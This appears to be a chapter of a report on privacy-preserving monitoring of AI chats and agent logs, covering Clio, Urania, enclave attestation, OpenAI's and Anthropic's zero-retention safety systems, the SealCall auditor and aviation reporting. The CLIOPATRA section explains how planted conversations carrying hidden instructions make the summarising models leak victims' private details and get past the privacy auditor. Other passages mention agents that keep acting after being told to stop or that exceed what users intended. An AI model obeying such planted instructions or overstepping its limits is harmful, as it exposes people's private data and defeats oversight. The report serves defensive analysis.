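Anthropic's Clio, which dates from December 2024, is the best-documented system of this kind. It was built for chatbot conversations, but the same steps apply to agent sessions. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it has five main stages:

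1. **Extraction.** A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Each answer is called a facet. The prompt tells the model to leave out identifying details, so a facet might read "the user asked for help deleting old build files".
2. **Clustering.** Another model converts each facet into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the facets that are close together.
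3. **Minimum size.** Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summaries.** A larger model reads a sample of facets from each cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. Its prompt also tells it to omit private information.
5. **Audit.** A model rates each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2.

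Analysts see the remaining descriptions and the size of each cluster. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. Clio hides conversations from analysts and readers, but Anthropic's servers still have to hold the text so that the models can process it.

### How accurate and private it was in tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on invented conversations about harmful topics.

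Staff also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations that covered several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. This is a concern for agent logs, because a session can contain hundreds of tool calls and a summary could leave out the only one that did damage.

To test privacy, the researchers had a model rate the text from 5,000 real conversations at each stage. About 10% of the original conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. After extraction, the share fell to about 1.5%, and the model rated none of the cluster descriptions unacceptable.

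The model that gave these ratings was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. However, researchers made the non-private examples by inserting fictional personal details into harmless descriptions. The tests therefore show that Clio rarely leaks obvious identifiers by accident, but not what happens when someone tries to cause a leak.

### From chats to agent sessions

Anthropic first used Clio on agents in October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer and wanted to find risks it had not anticipated. The privacy results above don't apply to safety runs like this one, because they skip the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

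Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy also used the company's privacy-preserving analysis tool. That spring, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies with Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). One group, the AI evaluator METR, studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations to estimate how much time the agent saves. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time.

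None of the three studies included business customers, so they left out the organisations with the most sensitive logs. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the conversations came from individual subscribers and free users, and that users in the Claude Code sample had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

The appendix also warns that a badly worded question can lead the model to report problems that don't exist. If a question asks what went wrong in each session and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every session. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. Such errors are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations.

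Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave the cluster descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a company's internal tool could be exposed this way, since many unrelated users would have to be using it. That is reasonable for data from individuals, but in data from businesses, one large company could have thousands of accounts using the same internal tool. The minimum cluster size should therefore count organisations instead of accounts.

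### The CLIOPATRA attack

In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tried to make Clio leak private information. Their attacker plants conversations similar enough to the victim's to end up in the same cluster. These contain hidden instructions for Clio's models to include the victim's private details in the cluster's description, which the attacker reads when the results come out.

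An attacker can exploit the minimum cluster size, which is meant to protect the victim. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations. The cluster then appears only if another conversation joins it, so its appearance suggests that it contains the victim's conversation.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could open accounts and read the published descriptions, but had no access to Anthropic's systems. The attacker also knew which models Clio used, its minimum cluster size, and the victim's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker wanted to learn which of 47 diseases the victim had.

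The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of Clio rather than the live system. They used 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, as background data. To these they added invented medical conversations for 100 victims, and they attacked one victim at a time. A model that guessed a victim's disease from age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time.

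| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct, using a text search | Correct, using a model to read the results | Victims for whom the attacker gave a confident answer | Confident answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen version. With Claude, the model Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for, the attacker gave a confident answer for only 17% of victims. But every confident answer was correct, so the attacker could tell which answers to trust.

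The attack worked less often on larger data sets because the planted conversations were less likely to join the victim's cluster. In a separate test with Claude, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack exposed 26% of victims with 1,000 background conversations and 2% with 100,000, which is still a serious failure for a system meant to protect everyone.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on requests to build an app and extracted a secret access key from 56% of them. The attacker knew the company's name and the type of app. This test was unusually favourable to the attacker, because every request told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly. Even so, the result shows that a model told to remove private details can't be relied on to remove credentials.

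Clio's auditing model flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had confidently extracted a disease across the four versions. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating. A more powerful model also flagged none. The auditor's explanations cited the absence of names and places, but a description with an age, a gender and a disease can reveal a lot to someone who already knows the patient.

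When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic called planted conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It argued that an attacker would not know the sampling period or the research question in advance, and that the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design, and point out that the Imperial College audit did not consider such people planting conversations.

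Random sampling is Anthropic's best argument. If a study used one conversation in 100, the victim's conversation would have only a 1% chance of being included, and the attacker would need to plant about 5,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. Secrecy would offer less protection for regular telemetry, because a monthly collection with fixed questions is predictable. Attackers might also be able to plant instructions without opening an account, because agent logs contain web pages, emails and bug reports written by outsiders.

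### Urania and the cost of a guarantee

Differential privacy was the most effective defence against CLIOPATRA. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that follows Clio's outline but limits how much any one conversation can affect the result.

Urania first chooses cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any whose noisy size is too small. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Finally, a model writes a description using only those keywords, without seeing any conversations. A hidden instruction in one conversation can therefore do little more than change that conversation's keywords.

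Each step uses part of the privacy budget, ε. The most private setting Liu and colleagues tested used a total of 5, with 2 for the cluster centres and 1 each for the cluster sizes, the keyword counts and the creation of the keyword list.

The researchers measured how much the privacy protection reduced topic coverage by comparing Urania with a simplified version of Clio, since Anthropic had not released the original. With no noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. With a total ε of 17, a very weak privacy guarantee, it covered 72%. With a total ε of 5, it covered only 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

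The descriptions also became vaguer. One user asked how to convert the last character of a file to hexadecimal in Bash, a command-line language. The simplified Clio filed this under scripting and command-line tasks, while Urania filed it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". AI judges preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time, but when they scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

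More data can make strong privacy practical. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini and reported a total ε of at most 0.04. This produced roughly 800 clusters, averaging about 2,600 conversations each. Clusters of that size are enough to describe popular uses of image generation, but they would not show a fault that affected a dozen sessions.

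Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a version of Urania that used the possible diseases as its keywords. At ε = 25, 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the model, because the noise often put the wrong disease in the description. At ε = 50, 58% to 100% were correct. An ε of 25 gives almost no formal privacy guarantee, so much of the protection at that setting probably came from the limits on what each conversation could contribute.

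Urania has two further weaknesses when applied to agent logs. It protects individual conversations rather than everything an organisation contributes, and its fixed keyword list is poorly suited to finding failures that nobody has named. Urania can build the list from the conversations themselves, but only from words that appear in enough conversations to hide the contribution of any one. By Liu and colleagues' formula, with ε = 1, five candidate words per conversation and a δ of one in 100,000, a word would have to appear in about 55 conversations to have an even chance of being included, and a word that appeared in only 12 would have almost no chance.

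### Secure enclaves and attestation

With both Clio and Urania, the company that runs the system can still read the logs. A secure enclave can prevent this by processing them in an isolated part of a computer, where the processor encrypts the memory so that the computer's operator can't read the data inside.

The sender also has to know what program is running in the enclave, since a dishonest operator could load one that copies everything out. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the exact software in the enclave and signs it. The sender checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program whose source code is public. If the fingerprints match, the sender encrypts the data with a key that only that program can use.

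Google uses this method in Recorder, its transcription app for Pixel phones, to learn what people record. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain the process in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*:

1. Google publishes the source code for its key service and its processing programs, and their fingerprints go into a public log that is hard to alter unnoticed.
2. The phone checks that its encryption key came from the published key service, running in an enclave.
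3. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that says which programs may process it, how much noise they must add and how many times they may use it.
4. The key service uses attestation to check each processing program before giving it a decryption key.
5. Inside an enclave, a small model called Gemma 3 4B sorts each transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The program resets the model after each transcript so that nothing carries over to the next.
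6. Another program adds up the categories and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the enclave.

The key service also records how often Google has used the data. Google can't reset this record by restarting the service, because that would also destroy the decryption keys.

This design handles hidden instructions much better than Clio does. The model reads one transcript at a time, and the noise limits how much any transcript can change the totals, whatever the model answers. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) point out in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal that person's answer.

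The slides for a 2026 talk published by USENIX describe the published Recorder figures as having a "user-level" ε of 1. But according to Cheu and colleagues, the system protects one upload. Protecting an upload is the same as protecting a user only if each user uploads once in the period. A deployer would therefore do better to combine its session logs into one monthly upload than to send them separately.

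### What attestation can't show

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of mistakes, so somebody still has to read the source code and watch the public log for changes. Attestation also doesn't prove that the data sent to the program is genuine, and Google's system can't prove that it deletes data on time.

The hardware has weaknesses. An operator may be able to learn something from side channels, such as how long a program takes, how large its encrypted files are or which parts of memory it uses. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet protect against these leaks, and they assume the chip's manufacturer isn't working with the operator. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly discover new side-channel flaws and expect to find more.

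The proposed solution adds cryptography so that a broken enclave would not expose anyone's data. Each phone encrypts its answer so that Google can add up the answers without decrypting them. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the noisy total, but not the individual answers. Google is applying this to SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content on the phone itself.

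This method can add numbers, but it can't run a language model on encrypted transcripts, so each phone has to classify its own data first. That would be less of a problem for agent logs, because a deployer already has them and could run a much larger model than a phone can, then send only the resulting categories. An enclave would be more useful if the vendor wanted to use its own secret detector, or if deployers couldn't run a good enough model themselves. In 2025, Google's production system used a model with only 4 billion parameters, which might struggle with long agent sessions, though Google was working on support for models of more than 20 billion.

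### Mathematics, hardware or a model's judgement

| Claim | What it depends on | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Clio's descriptions contain no private details | Models following instructions, minimum cluster sizes and staff review | Planted conversations |
| Urania's descriptions reveal little about one conversation | Mathematics | A programming error |
| Google can't read Recorder transcripts | Hardware and published code | A side channel or a flaw in the chip |
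| Recorder's published totals reveal little about one upload | Mathematics, provided the enclave runs the right program | A programming error |
| The categories describe what really happened | A model's judgement in all three systems | A badly worded question or a missed detail |

A deployer should put little trust in instructions telling a model to leave out secrets, because CLIOPATRA defeated that protection even when several models checked the same text. Mathematical guarantees offer the best protection for published results, and hardware protections add a useful barrier against the operator. But neither makes the categories accurate, so people would still have to compare a sample of them with the original sessions.

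Each of these systems would probably miss the 12 unauthorised deletions in the earlier example. A Clio study of 250,000 sessions, drawn at random from the month's 3 million, would contain about one of them. Even if Clio read every session, 12 would fall below a minimum cluster size of 50. The noise Urania adds would probably hide them, and a system like Recorder's could count them only if it had a suitable category.

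A deployer could use a model to search its logs for such failures, and the logs need not leave the deployer's systems. If the model found something new, staff could check the session and send the vendor a general description, such as "followed a link out of the project folder and deleted the files there". The vendor could then add that failure to the list of those that every deployer's software checks for, and collect a noisy count of how many organisations had seen it.

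## How do AI vendors monitor customers whose data they do not keep?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, lets automated software read it, and produces alerts that contain no prompts or responses. Both systems are new, and outsiders can check only part of what the companies say about them. The systems monitor mainly for serious misuse such as hacking, so they would probably miss many of the accidents described in earlier sections.

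### The dispute over 30-day logs

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days, starting with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule applied on every platform that offered these models. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their data, but organisations with zero data retention lost that protection when using these models. Anthropic's reviewers could read the stored data, and Anthropic logged each access in a record that the reviewers could not alter. It deleted the data after 30 days unless its automated systems had flagged something or the law required longer retention.

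Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. A company that lets another firm store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Some companies also handle legal files or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

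About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it said could detect such attacks while preserving zero data retention. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers, including eight members of a risk group for large US banks. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) described the announcement as a retreat after pushback from enterprises.

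EFS was not ready, so Anthropic promised eligible customers ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in the meantime. Until the public beta opened almost 12 weeks later, those customers could apparently use the models without the monitoring that Anthropic had called essential in August.

By December, some customers could use each system. OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on September 22. EFS entered public beta in the week of November 23, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) and other news reports. EFS works with Anthropic's own developer platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet with Microsoft Foundry, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic's September plan also included Claude Code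 and Claude Enterprise, but Pogorelec does not list them among the services in the beta. Customers must be eligible, and submitting the request form for Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* does not guarantee access.

### Why checking one request at a time fails

Under ordinary zero data retention, a vendor's software checks each request as it arrives and then discards it. Both companies say these checks fail to catch misuse that an attacker spreads over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

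Stolen credentials are another example. A thief who uses a company's access key may send requests that each look normal, so that only a change from the company's usual traffic reveals the theft. Pogorelec also mentions an operation that Anthropic described in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

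The companies make a similar argument about agents that misbehave without an attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. This argument is weaker for coding agents, because each request they send usually contains most of the session. A check on the last request alone could often find both the instruction to stop and the actions that followed. The vendor needs stored data mainly when the agent has condensed its history, or when the problem spans several sessions or agents.

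### How OpenAI's system works

OpenAI's implementation guide sets out most of the steps, which the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* describes:

1. A safety classifier refers a request for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
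3. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copies. If the customer adds its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt them.
4. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related records.
5. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer.

The first step could miss the attacks the system is meant to catch. Those attacks are made up of harmless-looking requests, which a classifier is unlikely to refer, so the system may have to rely on sampling. If an attack consists of five such requests and the system samples 10% of requests at random, the chance that it stores at least two of the five is only about 8%. OpenAI could do much better by sampling whole accounts, or by having the classifier refer requests that are only mildly suspicious.

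### How Anthropic's system works

EFS appears to store more. The customer keeps its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Pogorelec says it also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

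When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from the company's storage or feed it into the team's existing tools for security alerts. The team can then compare the case with the original conversations and decide what to do, without any Anthropic employee having to review anything.

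A customer can have customer-owned storage, customer-held keys or fully automated review without the other two. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring, and the data stay within the cloud company's systems. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data.

| | Anthropic's June policy | OpenAI's PSP with zero data retention | Anthropic's EFS with all options on |
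|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | All prompts and responses | Flagged and sampled ones | Prompts and responses |
| Where | Provider's servers | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
| For how long | 30 days, or longer if flagged | 30 days | Long enough for a rolling window |
| Who can hold keys | Provider, with a customer key as an option | OpenAI, with a customer key as an option | Customer |
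| Who runs the analysis | Provider | OpenAI | Anthropic or the cloud company |
| Who gets the alert | Provider | Customer, with category and severity to OpenAI | Customer |
| Whose staff may read the content | Provider's | Customer's | Customer's |

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, the customer now holds both the case and the alert, so Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it also learns that an alert exists.

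### OpenAI's other settings and exceptions

Zero data retention with PSP is one of several arrangements that OpenAI offers. An older setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps prompts and responses out of the logs that OpenAI uses to detect abuse, but some features may still store them to work. Ordinary zero data retention also blocks some of that storage.

OpenAI can withdraw either setting from a particular customer for particular models if it gives written notice in advance. It then has two alternatives:

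- **Private Retention with PSP**, formerly called "Eyes Off", stores encrypted content on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's staff may not review it unless the law requires them to. That exception suggests that OpenAI could decrypt the content if it had to.
- **Safety Retention** lets staff read content that a classifier has flagged as a possible violation. OpenAI reserves it for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

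Under every setting, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so staff can review them and make the reports US law requires.

OpenAI's dedicated API endpoint for agents is not eligible for zero data retention or for either of the alternatives above. It stores abuse logs for 30 days and keeps the agent's working data until someone deletes it. A deployer can avoid this by running the agent loop itself and sending each request through an eligible endpoint. But if the agent uses an outside tool server, that server's policy governs the data sent there, whatever the deployer has agreed with OpenAI.

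### What outsiders can check

A customer can see which records arrive in its account, when they expire and who has read them. It could also test the monitoring by staging an attack across several sessions and seeing whether it triggers an alert.

It is much harder to check what happens after the vendor's software reads a record. The software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, even if the customer holds a key. Anthropic warns customers that they may be charged for data leaving their cloud account, which suggests that at least some of the analysis happens outside it. The customer then has to trust that the software keeps no copy and that no employee can look at the text while it is in memory. Convective points out that OpenAI's promise concerns its personnel, and that automated systems still process the content.

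OpenAI has a technical white paper on PSP, which it had promised for September. A white paper lets experts look for weaknesses in the design, but it can't prove that OpenAI's servers follow it. Secure enclaves with attestation could come closer to proving that. In the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, argues for such tools because they offer stronger guarantees than a company's policies alone. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates are difficult because each new version changes the program that customers have to check.

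Independent assessors could help too. In November, OpenAI began letting four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such assessors would be well placed to measure how many attacks PSP misses and how many false alarms it raises. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave such figures when it announced its system.

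### A test of auditing encrypted actions

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) gives a university team's figures for a related task. It describes SealCall, which lets an outside company check an agent's actions without seeing them. Unlike PSP and EFS, SealCall checks each action before the agent carries it out.

The deployer's software converts the user's task, the proposed tool call and relevant parts of the history into a list of numbers. It then applies homomorphic encryption, which lets a server do arithmetic on the numbers without decrypting them. The auditor's server compares the list with encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns an encrypted similarity score for each example. The deployer's software decrypts the scores and blocks the call if the highest one exceeds a threshold.

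Encryption did not change the decision in any of the 760 comparisons, which covered SealCall and three other scoring methods. Preparing and scoring a call took 0.66 seconds on average, excluding network delays. An agent that took 200 actions in a two-hour session would be delayed by a little over two minutes in total.

The detection worked less well. Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 tool calls from two public benchmarks, of which 535 were unsafe. They set the threshold so that it would block at most 10% of safe calls in a separate calibration set. On the test calls, SealCall caught 82% of the unsafe calls and blocked 15% of the safe ones. They also tried logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, on the same numbers:

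| Type of call | Safe calls tested | Unsafe calls tested | Unsafe calls SealCall caught | Safe calls SealCall blocked | Unsafe calls logistic regression caught | Safe calls logistic regression blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 73 | 163 | 90% | 26% | 94% | 27% |
| Write | 148 | 187 | 93% | 28% | 99.5% | 12% |
| Publish | 36 | 103 | 72% | 29% | 91% | 28% |
| Execute | 9 | 9 | 18% | 2% | 33% | 11% |
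| Other | 451 | 73 | 62% | 8% | 89% | 7% |

Running commands is central to what coding agents do, and SealCall caught fewer than one in five of the unsafe "execute" calls. That figure is very uncertain because there were only nine such calls.

Logistic regression caught more unsafe calls of every type than SealCall did. It also works under encryption, and in a timing test it scored a call in a quarter of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe calls caught with the share of blocked calls that were unsafe, was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for SealCall. A version that saw only the tool's name, and not the task or the contents of the call, still scored 0.85, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether an auditor understands what the agent is doing.

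Luo and colleagues ran a harder test with 80 invented scenarios. Each had a safe and an unsafe case, and each case was worded in two ways. All four versions had the same tool call and history, and the safe and unsafe cases differed only in what the user had authorised, such as who was allowed to receive a message. Neither SealCall nor any of the simpler methods they tried judged all four versions correctly in any scenario. This is a serious weakness because such an auditor could not tell a wanted deletion, like those of the scratch tables, from an unwanted one.

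The false alarms would also be a nuisance. At the 8% rate for "other" calls, an agent that took 20 harmless actions in a session would have one or two of them blocked. Ordinary work may be easier to recognise than benchmark cases, many of which researchers designed to be difficult.

SealCall lets only the deployer decrypt the scores, so the auditor learns nothing about the result. This protects privacy very well, but the auditor cannot count how many calls its own service has blocked.

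### Appealing a false alarm

False alarms are a bigger problem for a vendor that can't see the content. The detector in the earlier example raised about 300 false alarms for every 11 true ones. If OpenAI received only the category and severity of alerts from such a detector, it could not tell which 4% of them were real. Suspending every customer with an alert would mostly punish innocent customers, while waiting for several alerts could give a real attacker more time.

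OpenAI lets customers appeal by choosing to share relevant information, but this might require them to reveal the text that zero data retention was meant to protect. A law firm whose research on a hacking case triggered an alert might be unable to share that text without risking legal privilege. The evidence could also expire after 30 days, so a customer that plans to appeal should save it immediately. Gogia warned that PSP is not a forensic record and that zero data retention only moves the work of investigating to the customer.

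To make an appeal less intrusive, the customer could share a redacted extract or let an independent reviewer with the right clearance read the conversations and report only a verdict. With EFS, the customer's own staff can dismiss a false alarm without asking Anthropic. This is simpler and more private, but it also lets a dishonest customer dismiss an alarm that was correct.

### When a customer ignores an alert

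Customers have a strong incentive to act on some alerts. A bank, for example, will want to cancel a stolen access key. The incentive is weaker when the victim is someone else, such as when a company's agent breaks into another firm's systems. An alert might also reach a security team that is too busy to read it, or an insider responsible for the misuse.

Under PSP, OpenAI would still have the category and severity, and could restrict the account if the alerts continued. It is unclear who would intervene under EFS, because Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for responding to an alert and describes no further step if the customer does nothing.

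Anthropic may never learn that several customers have the same fault, so others may remain exposed even if one customer handles its own alert perfectly. The 12 organisations in the earlier example might not receive any alerts, because accidentally deleting a shared folder is not among the kinds of misuse EFS is known to look for.

Neither company has described any plan to share these alerts with other vendors or with regulators, apart from the reports on child sexual abuse material. This leaves a gap in their argument for monitoring across conversations, because an attacker could ask Claude about a weakness in a company's software and ChatGPT about remote access, and neither vendor would see both requests.

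The alerts would be fairly easy to share, because they already leave out prompts and responses. OpenAI could start by publishing the number of alerts in each category per million requests. Those figures would include false alarms, so customers would also need to tell OpenAI whether each alert was correct.

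## What does aviation incident reporting show about sharing safety data?

Rival airlines have shared sensitive safety data for decades because independent organisations hold it and the law protects contributors. Yet in January 2025, 67 people died in a collision near an airport where automatic systems had recorded thousands of close encounters.

The United States has several aviation reporting systems. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary written accounts. Flight data monitoring uses data from recorders on board aircraft. A third programme, ASIAS, pools both kinds of data from many airlines.

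### Reports that go to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call, and the airline told only its own staff about it. That December, TWA flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. It asked NASA to receive the reports because it expected pilots would not trust a regulator that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's system started in April 1976.

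Suppose a pilot discovers that she has flown a holding pattern in the wrong direction because two charts disagreed. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what would happen to her report:

1. She sends a form online or by post, and NASA stamps it with the date.
2. Two analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics read it within five working days. If the hazard needs attention, they send an alert without her name to whoever can fix it.
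3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. One of them may phone her to clear up a point.
4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries her name and the date, which is her proof of filing, and deletes its own copy of those details.
5. After a final check, the anonymous account goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. Many never reach the public database. According to an older InvestigateWest article, NASA fully processed about 20% of reports.

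NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but its alerts lead to changes. After a 2023 alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and scheduled a correction. After another, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

In return for reporting, the pilot gets limited protection from penalties. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

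- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification on her part.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She filed her report within 10 days of the event, or of when she should have become aware of it.

The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and a regulation bars it from using the report against that person. The FAA can still build a case from other evidence, such as radar. These rules do not bind the person's employer or a court hearing a lawsuit.

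Aviation incident reports are good for discovering hazards but not for measuring how common they are. The FAA warns users that they should generally not infer trends from the database. NASA does not verify most accounts, and some groups of staff report far more readily than others. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft fell in turbulence. NASA (2021) recorded 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019 because air travel collapsed during the pandemic.

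Removing details also makes reports less useful. Until 1995, NASA left the make and model of the aircraft out of the database. The AI equivalent would be an incident database that did not name the agent, which would protect vendors well but do little to help their customers.

### Data from flight recorders

Flight data monitoring does not depend on anyone deciding to report. Foreign airlines adopted it before the FAA began promoting it in the United States, where it is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA).

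Sensors on the aircraft feed a recorder, and the airline collects the data by wireless link or on removable memory. Software converts the data into feet, knots and degrees, then looks for events outside limits the airline has chosen, such as an approach that was too fast. The airline's analysts check those events and look for trends. Around 2008, the Flight Safety Foundation counted 20 US airlines that did this routinely. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, 57 operators now have a FOQA programme.

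The airline keeps the detailed data. At least once a quarter, it shows its FAA inspector totals and trends that do not identify crews. Preparing them takes about 7.5 hours. Monthly counts from an agent deployer would probably take less time, once its software could produce them.

Two kinds of legal protection apply, one against disclosure and one against punishment. A 1996 law forbids the FAA to disclose safety information that companies provide voluntarily, if the information helps the FAA do its job and disclosure would discourage companies from providing it. The regulation 14 CFR Part 193 implements this law, and an FAA order applies it to flight data, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain the data through a freedom-of-information request. A separate rule stops the FAA from using data from an approved programme to penalise the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate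 acts.

Changes an airline makes to its own training or procedures rarely become public, so the best-documented results of flight data monitoring come from data that airlines pool.

### Pooling the data through MITRE

The FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in October 2007 with seven airlines. According to ASIAS, more than 220 operators have now signed up, including the airlines that make nearly all US commercial flights. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, runs the system. Each contributor still owns its data, and other contributors cannot look at it directly.

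In its early years, ASIAS ran queries across servers that belonged to the airlines, and MITRE kept no copies of their flight data, according to slides by Melby (2009). This closely resembles the earlier proposal for a vendor to send queries to deployers instead of collecting their logs. The participants did not agree to link different records of the same flight, such as a pilot's report and the recorder data, until 2015. Linking them made new kinds of analysis possible, including a 2021 study of abnormal signals from instrument landing systems. The recipient in an agent scheme could also start with queries and ask for more once deployers had seen how it behaved.

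Since 2010, airlines that contribute safety data have been able to compare their own figures with an anonymous industry norm. Deployers of AI agents might value the same service.

| System | Who can see identifying details | What the FAA sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, until it removes them | Alerts and anonymous accounts | Anonymous accounts |
| Flight data monitoring | The airline | That airline's totals and trends | Nothing |
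| ASIAS | Each contributor, for its own data | Pooled results | Occasional safety notices |

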